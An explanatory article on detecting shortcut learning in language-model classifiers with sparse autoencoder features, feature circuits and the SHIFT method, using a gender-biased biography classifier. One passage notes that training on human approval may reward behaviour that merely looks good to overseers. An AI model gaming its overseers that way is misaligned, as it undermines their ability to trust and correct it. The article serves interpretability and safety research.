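# Finding shortcuts and spurious cues in language models with sparse features

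## What are shortcuts and spurious cues, and why look for them inside a model?

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into categories. One common failure is shortcut learning, in which the classifier gets its examples right by using information unrelated to the task, then fails when that information no longer predicts the right answers. Most remedies rely on extra labelled data. A newer approach looks for the unrelated information inside the language model on which a text classifier is built. Its main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the language model's internal state into pieces that a person can often name.

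Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) give a simple example of the problem in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. The classifier can score perfectly on this data by using either the person's profession or the words "he" and "she", and nothing in the data favours one rule over the other.

The texts come from *Bias in Bios*, for which De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations. They removed the first sentence of each biography, which states the person's job, and had classifiers predict the job from the rest. Their made-up example describes a nurse called Nancy Lee, who has years of experience in weight loss surgery and patient support. The phrase "patient support" is evidence that she is a nurse, while "Nancy" and "she"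 are evidence only that she is a woman.

The duties that a biography describes are the *intended signal*, the information a classifier is supposed to use. Gender is a *spurious cue*, which correlates with the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. A *shortcut* is a decision rule, such as "if the subject is a woman, answer nurse", that relies on a spurious cue and fails when the cue no longer predicts the label.

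*Heuristic* is a looser term for a simple rule that applies to some inputs and favours some answers. The information it uses may be entirely relevant. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes a neuron in the language model Llama3-8B that is active on subtraction problems whose result lies between 150 and 180, and that raises the model's scores for numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, which equals 158, this rule is crude but sound, because the sizes of the two numbers should determine the answer.

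Older papers do not distinguish between the terms "shortcut" and "spurious cue". *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) used "heuristic" for a shortcut, the rule that a sentence implies any other sentence built from its words. Under this rule, "The doctor was paid by the actor" would imply "The doctor paid the actor". *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) explained the term "spurious correlation" as "misleading heuristics", which are also shortcuts.

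### Why ordinary testing misses a shortcut

Developers usually test a classifier on a random part of their data that they kept out of training. This shows whether the classifier has memorised its examples, but it cannot reveal a shortcut, because the held-out data contains the same coincidence as the training data.

As a toy example, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when position was no longer tied to shape. At least three rules fit the original pictures equally well: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Telling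 these rules apart requires pictures on which they give different answers, and someone has to decide which rule was intended.

Real tasks show the same pattern. McCoy and colleagues tested four systems that judge whether one sentence implies another. All four scored well on the standard test, but on sentences where the word-overlap rule and two related rules give the wrong answer, their accuracy was mostly below 10%. Guessing would give 50%. In the training data, 2,158 examples supported the overlap rule and 261 contradicted it, so training did little to discourage the rule.

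Newer language models still learn shortcuts, at least when they are small. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, trained models with about a billion parameters to tell positive from negative sentences, and planted a cue by putting negative sentences in capitals and positive ones in lower case. When 99% of the training examples carried the cue, Llama 3.2 1B got 49.0% of ordinary sentences right, no better than chance, compared with 93.2% when it was trained without the cue. The model trained with the cue scored about 51 points higher on test sentences that carried it than on ordinary ones.

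Marks and colleagues use two sets of biographies to show the difference. The *ambiguous set* contains only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicts profession perfectly. The *balanced set* has equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses, so gender and profession are independent. A classifier that uses only gender would score 100% on the ambiguous set and 50% on the balanced set.

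Even 50% flatters that rule, which is right about every male professor and wrong about every male nurse. Researchers therefore also report *worst-group accuracy*, where a group is one combination of label and cue. In the notation of *NeuronTune* (2025), for a classifier *f* and the test examples *D<sub>g</sub>* of each group *g*:

$$\text{WGA} = \min_{g}\ \text{Acc}(f, D_g)$$

The gender rule's worst-group accuracy is zero. The classifier that Marks and colleagues trained did not follow the rule exactly, and its worst-group accuracy was 24.4%. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy can be wide even when the training data include some counterexamples. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds using 4,795 photographs, of which only 56 showed a waterbird against land. Its accuracy on test photographs was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in its worst group.

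### What the usual remedies need

A developer with a labelled balanced set could simply train on it. The established remedies require less than that, but they all need something the ambiguous set lacks.

One family of methods gives rare groups more weight in training. Another, group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises error on the worst group instead of average error. Sagawa and colleagues combined it with measures against overfitting and raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks. Their method requires a group label on every training example and at least one example in every group. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) describes the extreme case, a perfect spurious correlation, in which some groups are missing from the training data. The ambiguous set is such a case because it contains only male professors and female nurses. The gender rule makes no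 mistakes on either group, so minimising worst-group error does not penalise it. Reweighting also fails, since there are no male nurses to give more weight to.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed replacing only the trained network's final layer and fitting the new one on a small set in which all groups are equally represented. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) describes the underlying hypothesis that the network has learned both the intended signal and the spurious cue, but its final layer gives the cue too much weight. Retraining only the final layer reduces the number of specially selected examples needed, but still requires some.

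Some methods work without group labels by using a classifier's mistakes to infer which examples break the shortcut. But a classifier trained on the ambiguous set may make no mistakes. One such method, Just Train Twice, trains a model, finds its errors, and trains again with more weight on those examples. Singh warned that under heavy bias the first round may produce too few errors to learn from. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) also works without group labels, but it needs held-out data with varied cues, including examples that the classifier gets wrong.

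Concept erasure finds the direction along which the numbers a network computes internally differ between men and women, and removes it. In the ambiguous set, that direction also separates professors from nurses, so erasing it would remove the intended signal along with the cue. Gender labels from another collection of texts would avoid this problem, but only a developer who already suspects that the model relies on gender would know to use them.

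Knowing what the cue is does not always make it possible to remove it either. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the biographies. This narrowed the gaps between women and men in how often the classifiers recognised their occupation, but did not close them, and the gaps still followed the existing gender imbalance of each occupation. Other words in the biographies still indicated gender. The researchers compared this to orchestra auditions behind a curtain, where the sound of a candidate's shoes can still reveal the candidate's gender.

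The shortage of suitable data is also a practical problem. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared five correction methods on image tasks with scarce and heavily biased data. Four needed group labels, and an automatic tool for producing these labels worked poorly with complex cues and very small groups. The held-out data used to choose between versions of a model also had too few counterexamples to make the choice reliable. The fifth method, which adds altered copies of images to the training data, did not need group labels and was the most consistently effective.

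Marks and colleagues gave two reasons to care about the worst case, in which no counterexamples exist. First, each category sometimes comes from its own source, as when scans of sick and healthy patients come from different hospitals. Second, when a model learns from human approval, good behaviour and behaviour that merely looks good to the overseer may earn the same reward throughout training, in which case the labels cannot distinguish them.

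### From activations to features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer, the model represents every token as a list of numbers, called its *activations*. Any trace a shortcut leaves must be in these activations.

The simplest tool for reading them is a *probe*, a small classifier, usually linear, that takes activations as input. The biography classifier is a probe. Marks and colleagues ran each biography through Pythia-70M, a small language model, averaged the activations over all tokens at the second-to-last layer, and fitted a logistic regression to the result. They left the language model unchanged.

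Probes have two drawbacks for finding shortcuts. They need labels, so someone must think of the cue before looking for it. And a successful probe shows that information is present, which is weaker than showing that the model relies on it. In one of Singh's experiments the planted cue was a prefix, "Speaker 1" or "Speaker 2". Probes could read it easily from the activations of both models, yet Gemma 3 1B still got 84.2% of ordinary sentences right with the prefix in 99% of its training data. (Llama fared worse, with a gap of about 30 points between test sentences with and without the prefix.)

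An alternative is to inspect the activations one number at a time. Each number is the output of a *neuron*, but a neuron rarely corresponds to a single concept such as gender or nursing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The paper's suggested explanation is superposition, in which a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, which works because few of the concepts occur at once.

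If that is right, the meaningful units are directions that cut across many neurons. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) tries to recover them. It rewrites an activation vector **x** as a sum:

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{i} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$$

Each **v**<sub>i</sub> is a direction of length one that the SAE has learned, and *f<sub>i</sub>*(**x**) is how strongly that direction is active on the current input. Together they make up a *feature*, which some papers call a latent. The full set of features is the SAE's *dictionary*. The bias **b** is the same for every input, and the error term **ε**(**x**) is whatever the SAE failed to reproduce. In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained, the dictionary had 64 times as many features as the activation vector had entries, and the error accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations.

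The SAE computes all the feature activations in one step:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}) + \mathbf{b}_e\big)$$

Here *W<sub>e</sub>* is a matrix of learned weights, **b**<sub>e</sub> is a second learned constant, and ReLU turns negative values into zero, so that a feature is either off or active to some positive degree. Writing **x̂** for the reconstruction, which is the sum without the error term, training minimises

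$$\mathcal{L} = \|\hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x}\|_2 + \lambda \|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_1$$

The first part penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the sum of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Some SAEs drop the second part and instead keep only a fixed number of the largest activations. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that few features should be active at once because a large body of text covers very many concepts, while any one sentence contains only a handful.

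This objective uses no labels for profession, gender or anything else. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, stress that the method needs only unlabelled activations. This makes it attractive for the ambiguous set, where the labels cause the problem.

The features come without names, so people have to interpret and label them. To do this, Marks and colleagues looked at the passages of general text where each feature was most active, and at the words whose probability changed most when they switched it off. One feature was active on female-related words in biographies of women and made words like "husband" and "née" more likely. Another was active on "nurse" and "RN". They labeled the first as related to gender and the second as related to profession.

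On a scale from 0 to 100, human raters gave the features that mattered most to the biography classifier an average interpretability score of 81.5, compared with 36.0 for the corresponding neurons. The raters were machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety, so other people might have found the features harder to interpret. The raters also tended to describe what a text was about and overlook grammatical patterns. Dictionaries are far too large to label by hand, so researchers often have a language model compare texts that strongly activate a feature with texts that do not, and propose a description. They can then score the description by how well it predicts the feature's activity on other texts.

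A label is a guess about what a feature does. *Ablation* tests the guess by setting the feature to zero, or to its average value over some data, and running the rest of the computation to see what changes. Setting feature *i* to zero while keeping the error term turns **x** into **x** − *f<sub>i</sub>*(**x**)**v**<sub>i</sub> and leaves every other feature in the sum unchanged. If the classifier's answers then change, it was using that feature. A developer can also use ablation to repair the classifier, by leaving a feature ablated if they judge it irrelevant to the task.

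This only helps if people can find the cue without knowing it in advance and remove it without harming the intended signal. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are strongest at discovering unknown concepts and less useful for acting on concepts someone can already name. Removing a cue is harder when a feature mixes it with the intended signal. For example, a feature that is active on nursing words mainly in biographies of women would partly reflect both, and switching it off would remove some of the information the classifier needs.

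## How does a sparse feature circuit show which cues a classifier uses?

About 1,900 SAE features are active in Pythia-70M on an average token, based on the figures Marks and colleagues give for their SAEs. Most of these features don't affect whether the biography classifier answers "professor" or "nurse". A *sparse feature circuit* is the small set of features that most affect a chosen behaviour, together with the links between them. A person can read and name a few dozen features, and these should include any cue the classifier relies on, even one nobody suspected.

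To build a circuit, the researcher makes the features part of the model's computation and chooses a number that measures the behaviour. The researcher then estimates how much each feature changes that number and discards every feature and link whose effect is too small.

### Making features part of the model

Each layer of Pythia-70M has two parts. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. Both add their output to the *residual stream*, a running total that passes from layer to layer. Marks and colleagues trained separate SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream in each of the six layers, and one more on the token embeddings that the computation starts with, for a total of 19.

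The method replaces the activation vector at each point with its SAE decomposition, including the error term. The decomposition adds up to the original vector, so the model's output does not change. But each feature's activation is now a separate number, which a researcher can alter without changing the others. Features and error terms become the *nodes* of a graph, and a feature that is active on two tokens counts as two nodes.

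The circuit's error terms keep whatever the SAEs fail to capture in the graph. Without them, the model would run on imperfect reconstructions, and the circuit would describe a slightly different model. Researchers can measure the effect of these terms but can't interpret them.

The error terms cause a problem in the later steps, which use gradients to measure how fast the output changes as a node changes. The software computes the error as the original vector minus the reconstruction, so raising a feature changes the reconstruction and the error by equal and opposite amounts. Their sum stays the same, and every feature's gradient is zero. Marks and colleagues avoid this by treating the error as a constant when computing the feature gradients.

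### The indirect effect of a feature

The output measure *m* depends on the behaviour under study. For a classifier, Marks and colleagues suggest the loss −log *C*(*y*|*x*), where *C*(*y*|*x*) is the probability the classifier gives the correct label *y* for the text *x*. The loss is near zero when this probability is close to 1, and it grows as the probability falls.

The *indirect effect* of a node is the change in *m* when someone alters that node alone and lets the rest of the computation run on. Where inputs come in matched pairs, the new value comes from the other member of the pair:

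$$\text{IE}(m;\mathbf{a};x_{\text{clean}},x_{\text{patch}}) = m\big(x_{\text{clean}}\,|\,\text{do}(\mathbf{a}=\mathbf{a}_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

For example, the clean input can be "The teacher" and the patch input "The teachers", with *m* defined as the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The model runs on "The teacher", but with node **a** set to its value on "The teachers". If *m* rises sharply, that node carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

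Biographies do not come in such pairs. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that matched inputs are feasible for sentences built from a template and much harder to construct for natural text. For single inputs, Marks and colleagues set the node to zero instead:

$$\text{IE}(m;\mathbf{a};x) = m\big(x\,|\,\text{do}(\mathbf{a}=\mathbf{0})\big) - m(x)$$

When *m* is the loss, a positive effect means the node helped the classifier predict the correct label. On the ambiguous set, gender features and profession features both have positive effects because both predict the correct label. The indirect effect identifies the features the classifier uses, but a person still has to judge which of them it should use.

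### Estimating many effects at once

Measuring an indirect effect exactly takes a separate run of the model for every node. At 1,900 active features per token, a single biography of 100 tokens would need about 190,000 runs. *Attribution patching* replaces them with one estimate based on gradients. It asks how steeply *m* changes as the node starts to move, and assumes that the slope stays the same all the way to the new value:

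$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{atp}} = \nabla_{\mathbf{a}} m\big|_{\mathbf{a}=\mathbf{a}_{\text{clean}}}\,(\mathbf{a}_{\text{patch}}-\mathbf{a}_{\text{clean}})$$

This needs only two forward passes through the model and one backward pass, however many nodes there are. A more expensive estimate uses *integrated gradients*, which averages the slope at several points between the two values:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{ig}} = \boldsymbol{\delta}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\nabla_{\mathbf{a}} m\big|_{\mathbf{a}=\mathbf{a}_k}, \qquad \boldsymbol{\delta}=\mathbf{a}_{\text{patch}}-\mathbf{a}_{\text{clean}}, \qquad \mathbf{a}_k=\mathbf{a}_{\text{patch}}-\tfrac{k}{N}\,\boldsymbol{\delta}$$

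Marks and colleagues use *N* = 10, so the points **a**<sub>*k*</sub> start at the new value and stop one step short of the original. For single inputs, zero replaces **a**<sub>patch</sub> in both formulas. The second estimate takes more computation as *N* and the depth of the model increase, because nodes that feed into one another need separate passes.

A toy classifier shows why the extra computation can be worthwhile. Suppose it has one gender feature, *g* = 2, and one profession feature, *p* = 1. It computes the score 3*g* + *p* and applies the sigmoid function σ to get the probability of the correct label. With both features active, the score is 7 and the loss, −log σ(7), is 0.0009. Setting *g* to zero lowers the score to 1 and raises the loss to 0.3133. The true indirect effect of the gender feature is this increase in loss, 0.312.

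Attribution patching takes the slope at the starting point:

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial g} = -3\,\big(1-\sigma(7)\big) \approx -0.00273$$

Multiplying the gradient by the change in *g*, which is −2, gives an estimate of 0.0055, too small by a factor of 57. The classifier is so confident that reducing *g* slightly barely changes the loss, but removing *g* changes it a lot. *Beyond Patching* describes this as a known failure of the one-gradient estimate.

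Integrated gradients evaluates the slope at *g* = 0, 0.2, 0.4, ..., 1.8 and gives 0.399. This is about 28% too high because the ten points include *g* = 0, where the slope is steepest, and leave out *g* = 2, where it is flattest. Using the middle of each interval instead would give 0.309. But the error doesn't matter for deciding which features to keep. Marks and colleagues kept nodes with an effect above 0.1 in their biography circuit. At that threshold, integrated gradients would keep the toy classifier's most important feature, which attribution patching would drop.

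Real features are usually less extreme. Marks and colleagues checked attribution patching on 30 sentences and found it accurate for most nodes, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients was clearly better there, so they used it throughout.

On larger models that choice becomes expensive. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, put the cost of integrated gradients at about 25 GPU-days per task for models with eight billion parameters or more. They found that most of the error in attribution patching comes from the way the rest of the network bends in response to a change, and that the curvature at the altered component itself is almost useless for predicting it. They therefore add a second-order term to the estimate. With **δ** for the change in the node and *H* for the matrix of second derivatives of *m*:

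$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{hvp}} = \nabla_{\mathbf{a}} m\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\boldsymbol{\delta}^{\top}H\boldsymbol{\delta}$$

The simple estimate is safe when the size of the second term relative to the first is near zero, but its error may be as large as the estimate itself when this ratio is near one. In the toy classifier the ratio is 3.0, and the correction only raises the estimate from 0.0055 to 0.022 because the jump from 2 to 0 is too large for a single step. Splitting the jump into five steps gives 0.27. On Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and Wang's five-step version reduced the error by up to 82%. They worked with ordinary model components and did not measure how much more curvature an SAE's own nonlinearity adds.

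A second remedy is to measure a few effects exactly and use them to correct the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, showed that this works because the errors on a given prompt tend to lie in the same direction. On Gemma-2-9B, the correction lowered the average error by 17–26% compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates.

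They also point out that accurate estimates for single components do not guarantee a good circuit, because a circuit involves altering many components together. In the toy classifier, zeroing the profession feature alone raises the loss by 0.0016, zeroing the gender feature alone raises it by 0.312, and zeroing both raises it by 0.692, more than twice the sum. The profession feature looks useless only because the gender feature already determines the answer. A circuit computed on the ambiguous set can therefore miss parts of the intended signal that the classifier would depend on if the cue were removed.

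### From scores to a circuit

Marks and colleagues combine the scores from individual biographies into one circuit. Because a word like "she" can occur anywhere in a biography, they add up a feature's effects over all tokens and then average over biographies, so the feature appears in the circuit once. In template sentences, the word at a given position always has the same role, so they keep the positions separate and average only over sentences.

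A sparse feature circuit includes every node whose average effect exceeds a threshold in absolute value. It therefore includes features that push the model towards wrong answers as well as those that help. It can also omit a feature that helps on half the examples and hurts equally on the other half, since its average effect is close to zero.

The links, or *edges*, get scores of the same kind. For an edge from an upstream node **u** to a downstream node **d**, the estimate multiplies the effect of **u** on **d** by the effect of **d** on the output:

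$$\widehat{\text{IE}}(m;\mathbf{u}\to\mathbf{d}) = \nabla_{\mathbf{d}}m\;\nabla_{\mathbf{u}}\mathbf{d}\;(\mathbf{u}_{\text{patch}}-\mathbf{u}_{\text{clean}})$$

Some of this influence between the residual streams of two consecutive layers passes through the attention and MLP nodes between them. Marks and colleagues subtract that share from the direct edge to avoid counting it twice. They then remove weak edges using a second threshold.

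The circuit for the biography classifier on Pythia-70M has 67 features, using thresholds of 0.1 for nodes and 0.01 for edges. Many of them detect gendered pronouns or names. A few relate to profession, including the nursing feature and another that is active on passages about science and academia. The same procedure on Gemma-2-2B, which is about 30 times larger, gave 46 features. The procedure used only the labels "professor" and "nurse" and was not set up to look for gender. SHIFT starts from this circuit, and a person then reviews the features and ablates those that are irrelevant to the task.

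A circuit can also show that several mechanisms produce what looks like one behaviour. Marks and colleagues used an algorithm to sort passages of general text into thousands of groups according to what happened inside Pythia-70M as it predicted the next token, then computed a circuit for each group. In one group, the model continued numbered sequences such as "Chapter 1, Chapter 2, Chapter 3". Its circuit contained features that increase numbers in general and much narrower features that detect when a particular number followed the same word earlier in the text. A classifier could likewise combine several cues that all produce the same answers, and accuracy alone would not distinguish them. The researchers describe evaluating these automatically found circuits as an open problem.

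### Does the circuit account for the behaviour?

A list of plausible features is weak evidence by itself, because the features that matter most could lie outside it. Marks and colleagues therefore test a circuit by switching off everything else. Let *m*(*C*) be the average output measure when only the nodes of circuit *C* work normally and every other node is fixed at its average value. Let *M* be the full model and ∅ the empty circuit, in which every node is fixed. *Faithfulness* is the share of the model's performance that the circuit preserves:

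$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

*Completeness* tests the model with the circuit switched off and the rest left running. It uses the faithfulness formula with *M* \ *C*, the model without the circuit, in place of *C*. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness score is better, despite the name.

The test behaviour was subject–verb agreement, the choice between "is" and "are" or "has" and "have". It used four kinds of sentence:

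| Structure | Example | Verb to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents … | is / are |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers … | likes / like |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like … | does / do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars … | has / have |

The last two are harder because a noun that differs in number from the subject can come between the subject and its verb. Each sentence had a partner that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural.

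On sentences not used to find the circuits, feature circuits of about 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance, averaged over the four structures, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half. For Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 500 nodes and 50,000 neurons. Switching off only a few nodes of the feature circuit destroyed the models' performance, whereas it took hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma. These scores cover only the later two-thirds of each circuit, because components in the early layers respond to particular words and the test sentences contained different words from those used to find the circuits.

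The comparison with neurons is less one-sided because some nodes in the feature circuits are error terms. Each error term is a whole vector, which can carry far more information than a single neuron. When Marks and colleagues removed the error terms of the attention and MLP outputs, the circuits lost some faithfulness. When they removed those of the residual stream, performance broke down severely. The circuits therefore reproduce the model's behavior partly through nodes that nobody can interpret.

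Marks and colleagues also put neurons at a disadvantage by counting the entries of a component's output vector as its neurons. An MLP computes its output from a longer list of inner numbers, after applying a nonlinear function to each. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B with these inner numbers. The circuits built from them were about 100 times smaller than those built from MLP outputs. They then replaced integrated gradients with RelP, a method that treats the model's nonlinear steps as linear when computing gradients and needs only one backward pass. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching SAE features.

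The better argument for building circuits from SAE features is therefore that people can interpret them, not that the circuits are small. In the ratings by machine-learning researchers, the features that mattered most for agreement across a relative clause scored 62.3 out of 100 for interpretability, compared with 52.8 for randomly chosen features and 30.2 for the most important neurons. But these were again output neurons, so the ratings don't show how inner neurons would have scored. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit of inner neurons is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

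A feature circuit small enough to label by hand can miss much of the model's performance. Marks and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement across a relative clause in Pythia-70M, and raised the threshold for including nodes until 86 remained, few enough to label by hand. This circuit had a faithfulness of 0.21, meaning it accounted for about a fifth of the model's performance. In Gemma-2-2B, the circuit needed 223 nodes to reach the same score.

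The small circuit is at least easy to follow. In "The girl that the teacher sees", some features detect that "girl" is singular and directly favour singular verbs. Others detect where the relative clause begins and ends, and carry the subject's grammatical number to the last word of the clause, where the model predicts "has" or "have". In Pythia-70M, more than 85% of the features also appear in the circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase, which suggests that the model handles the two structures in much the same way. Gemma also has features that track a noun's number until its phrase ends.

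### Tracing one prompt at a time

A feature circuit of this kind describes a model's behavior across a whole dataset. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduces a successor method from Anthropic that produces an *attribution graph*, which describes how a model arrived at one token on one prompt.

They build it from *transcoders* instead of SAEs. An SAE takes in an activation vector and reproduces the same vector. A transcoder takes in what goes into an MLP and reproduces what comes out, so its features stand in for the MLP's computation as well as describing its result. In the *cross-layer* version that Ameisen and colleagues use, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If **a**<sup>ℓ′</sup> is the vector of feature activations at layer ℓ′, the reconstructed MLP output at layer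 ℓ is:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

Putting these reconstructions in place of all the MLPs gives a *replacement model*. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. (The researchers had left out prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident.)

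To study one prompt they go further. They hold the attention patterns and the normalisation factors at the values they had in the original model, and add error terms that make up the difference between the two models' activations. The output then matches exactly. It also becomes possible to trace every direct influence between features without the approximations of the earlier method, because all the steps between two features are now linear. The weight of an edge from feature *s* to feature *t* is the activation of *s* times a fixed connection strength:

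$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

All the edges coming into a feature add up to its input. A pruning step then removes nodes with little influence on the output, which typically cuts the total number of nodes tenfold while reducing the share of the behaviour explained by 20%. In one example, the model completed the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph contained three main paths, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", each leading through features that promote the word's first letter.

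The exactness applies to the replacement model, which may work differently from the original. Ameisen and colleagues therefore suppressed features in the original model and compared the effects with the graph's predictions. The strength of one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature on the second. When they made the same change in both models, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged over subsequent layers.

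Because attention is held fixed, a graph can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature active on tokens that follow "(B)", but didn't show how the model had picked that option. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to explain attention patterns in terms of features. Error terms can also hide the crucial step. When the prompt was a request for malware with scrambled capital letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show why the model refused.

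For finding shortcuts, the difference in scope matters more than the difference in components. A graph for a single biography could reveal a cue that decides that case but is too rare to show up in an average over thousands of others. To learn whether the classifier relies on the cue in general, a researcher would need graphs for many biographies and a way to match features between them. Matching features can be difficult. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. They deal with this by grouping similar features by hand, which is slow and probably loses information.

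In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), Yin, Wei and colleagues regard the two kinds of description as complementary, although their own regression-based method, which needs less computation, produces one circuit per task. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made attribution graphs available for popular open-weight models, and researchers have since applied them to questions such as how models add numbers. But a shortcut is a regularity across a dataset, so a circuit averaged over the training examples is the more direct way to look for one.

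## Does removing the spurious features repair the classifier?

A feature circuit lists what a classifier uses. SHIFT, short for Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming, has a person go through the list and switch off whatever the classifier should not be using. Marks and colleagues describe four steps:

1. Compute a feature circuit for the classifier on its training data, with the loss −log *C*(*y*|*x*) as the output measure.
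2. Inspect each feature in the circuit and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Ablate the irrelevant features.
4. If necessary, train the classifier further on the same data, with the ablations in place.

The steps don't require any biographies of male nurses or female professors, because the person's judgement replaces these counterexamples.

### The biography experiment

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on the Pythia-70M biography classifier. They judged 55 of the circuit's 67 features irrelevant and kept the other 12, including the nursing feature. They set the 55 to zero and measured accuracy on the balanced set. Then they refitted the probe to the ambiguous set, with the 55 features still at zero, and measured again. Refitting did not change the language model's weights. Judging the features required no extra labels or biographies.

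The researchers compared SHIFT with several alternatives, including an *oracle*, a classifier trained on the balanced set with the correct profession labels. Marks and colleagues tuned the probe's training settings to suit the original classifier and the oracle, so the settings do not favour SHIFT. These are the accuracies on the balanced set, in per cent:

| Pythia-70M | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
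|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| Random features ablated | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |

The gender column gives the accuracy of the same answers when the label is gender instead of profession. "Nurse" is correct for every woman and "professor" for every man, so a classifier that ignores gender scores 50%.

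Taken together, profession accuracy *P* and gender accuracy *G* show how a classifier does on biographies that fit the training pattern and on those that break it. If the four groups are of equal size, then:

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{fit}} = P + G - \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{Acc}_{\text{break}} = P - G + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The original classifier is about 99% accurate on the familiar kind of biography (male professors and female nurses) and 25% accurate on the other kind (male nurses and female professors). Switching off 55 features lowered the first figure to about 92% and raised the second to about 85%. Retraining then raised both, to about 95% and 91%. The retrained classifier matched the oracle on profession accuracy and came within 3 points of it in the worst group.

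To check whether the shortcut might be so fragile that almost any disturbance would break it, Marks and colleagues ablated the same number of randomly chosen SAE features, which had essentially no effect. This control is easy to pass because most SAE features do not affect the classifier. Ablating 55 features chosen at random from the 67 in the circuit would be a harder test. On average, that would remove 45 of the irrelevant features and 10 of the 12 relevant ones.

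A skyline is a comparison method that has information SHIFT lacks. The *feature skyline*, which tests the human judgements, uses the balanced set to find the 55 circuit features with the greatest effect on gender accuracy, and ablates them. Its profession accuracy was the same as SHIFT's and its worst-group accuracy was 13 points lower, so using human judgement instead of labels did not reduce accuracy on either measure. The skyline is therefore not a true upper limit. It ranks features one at a time by their effect on gender accuracy, and the top 55 may not be the best set to remove together.

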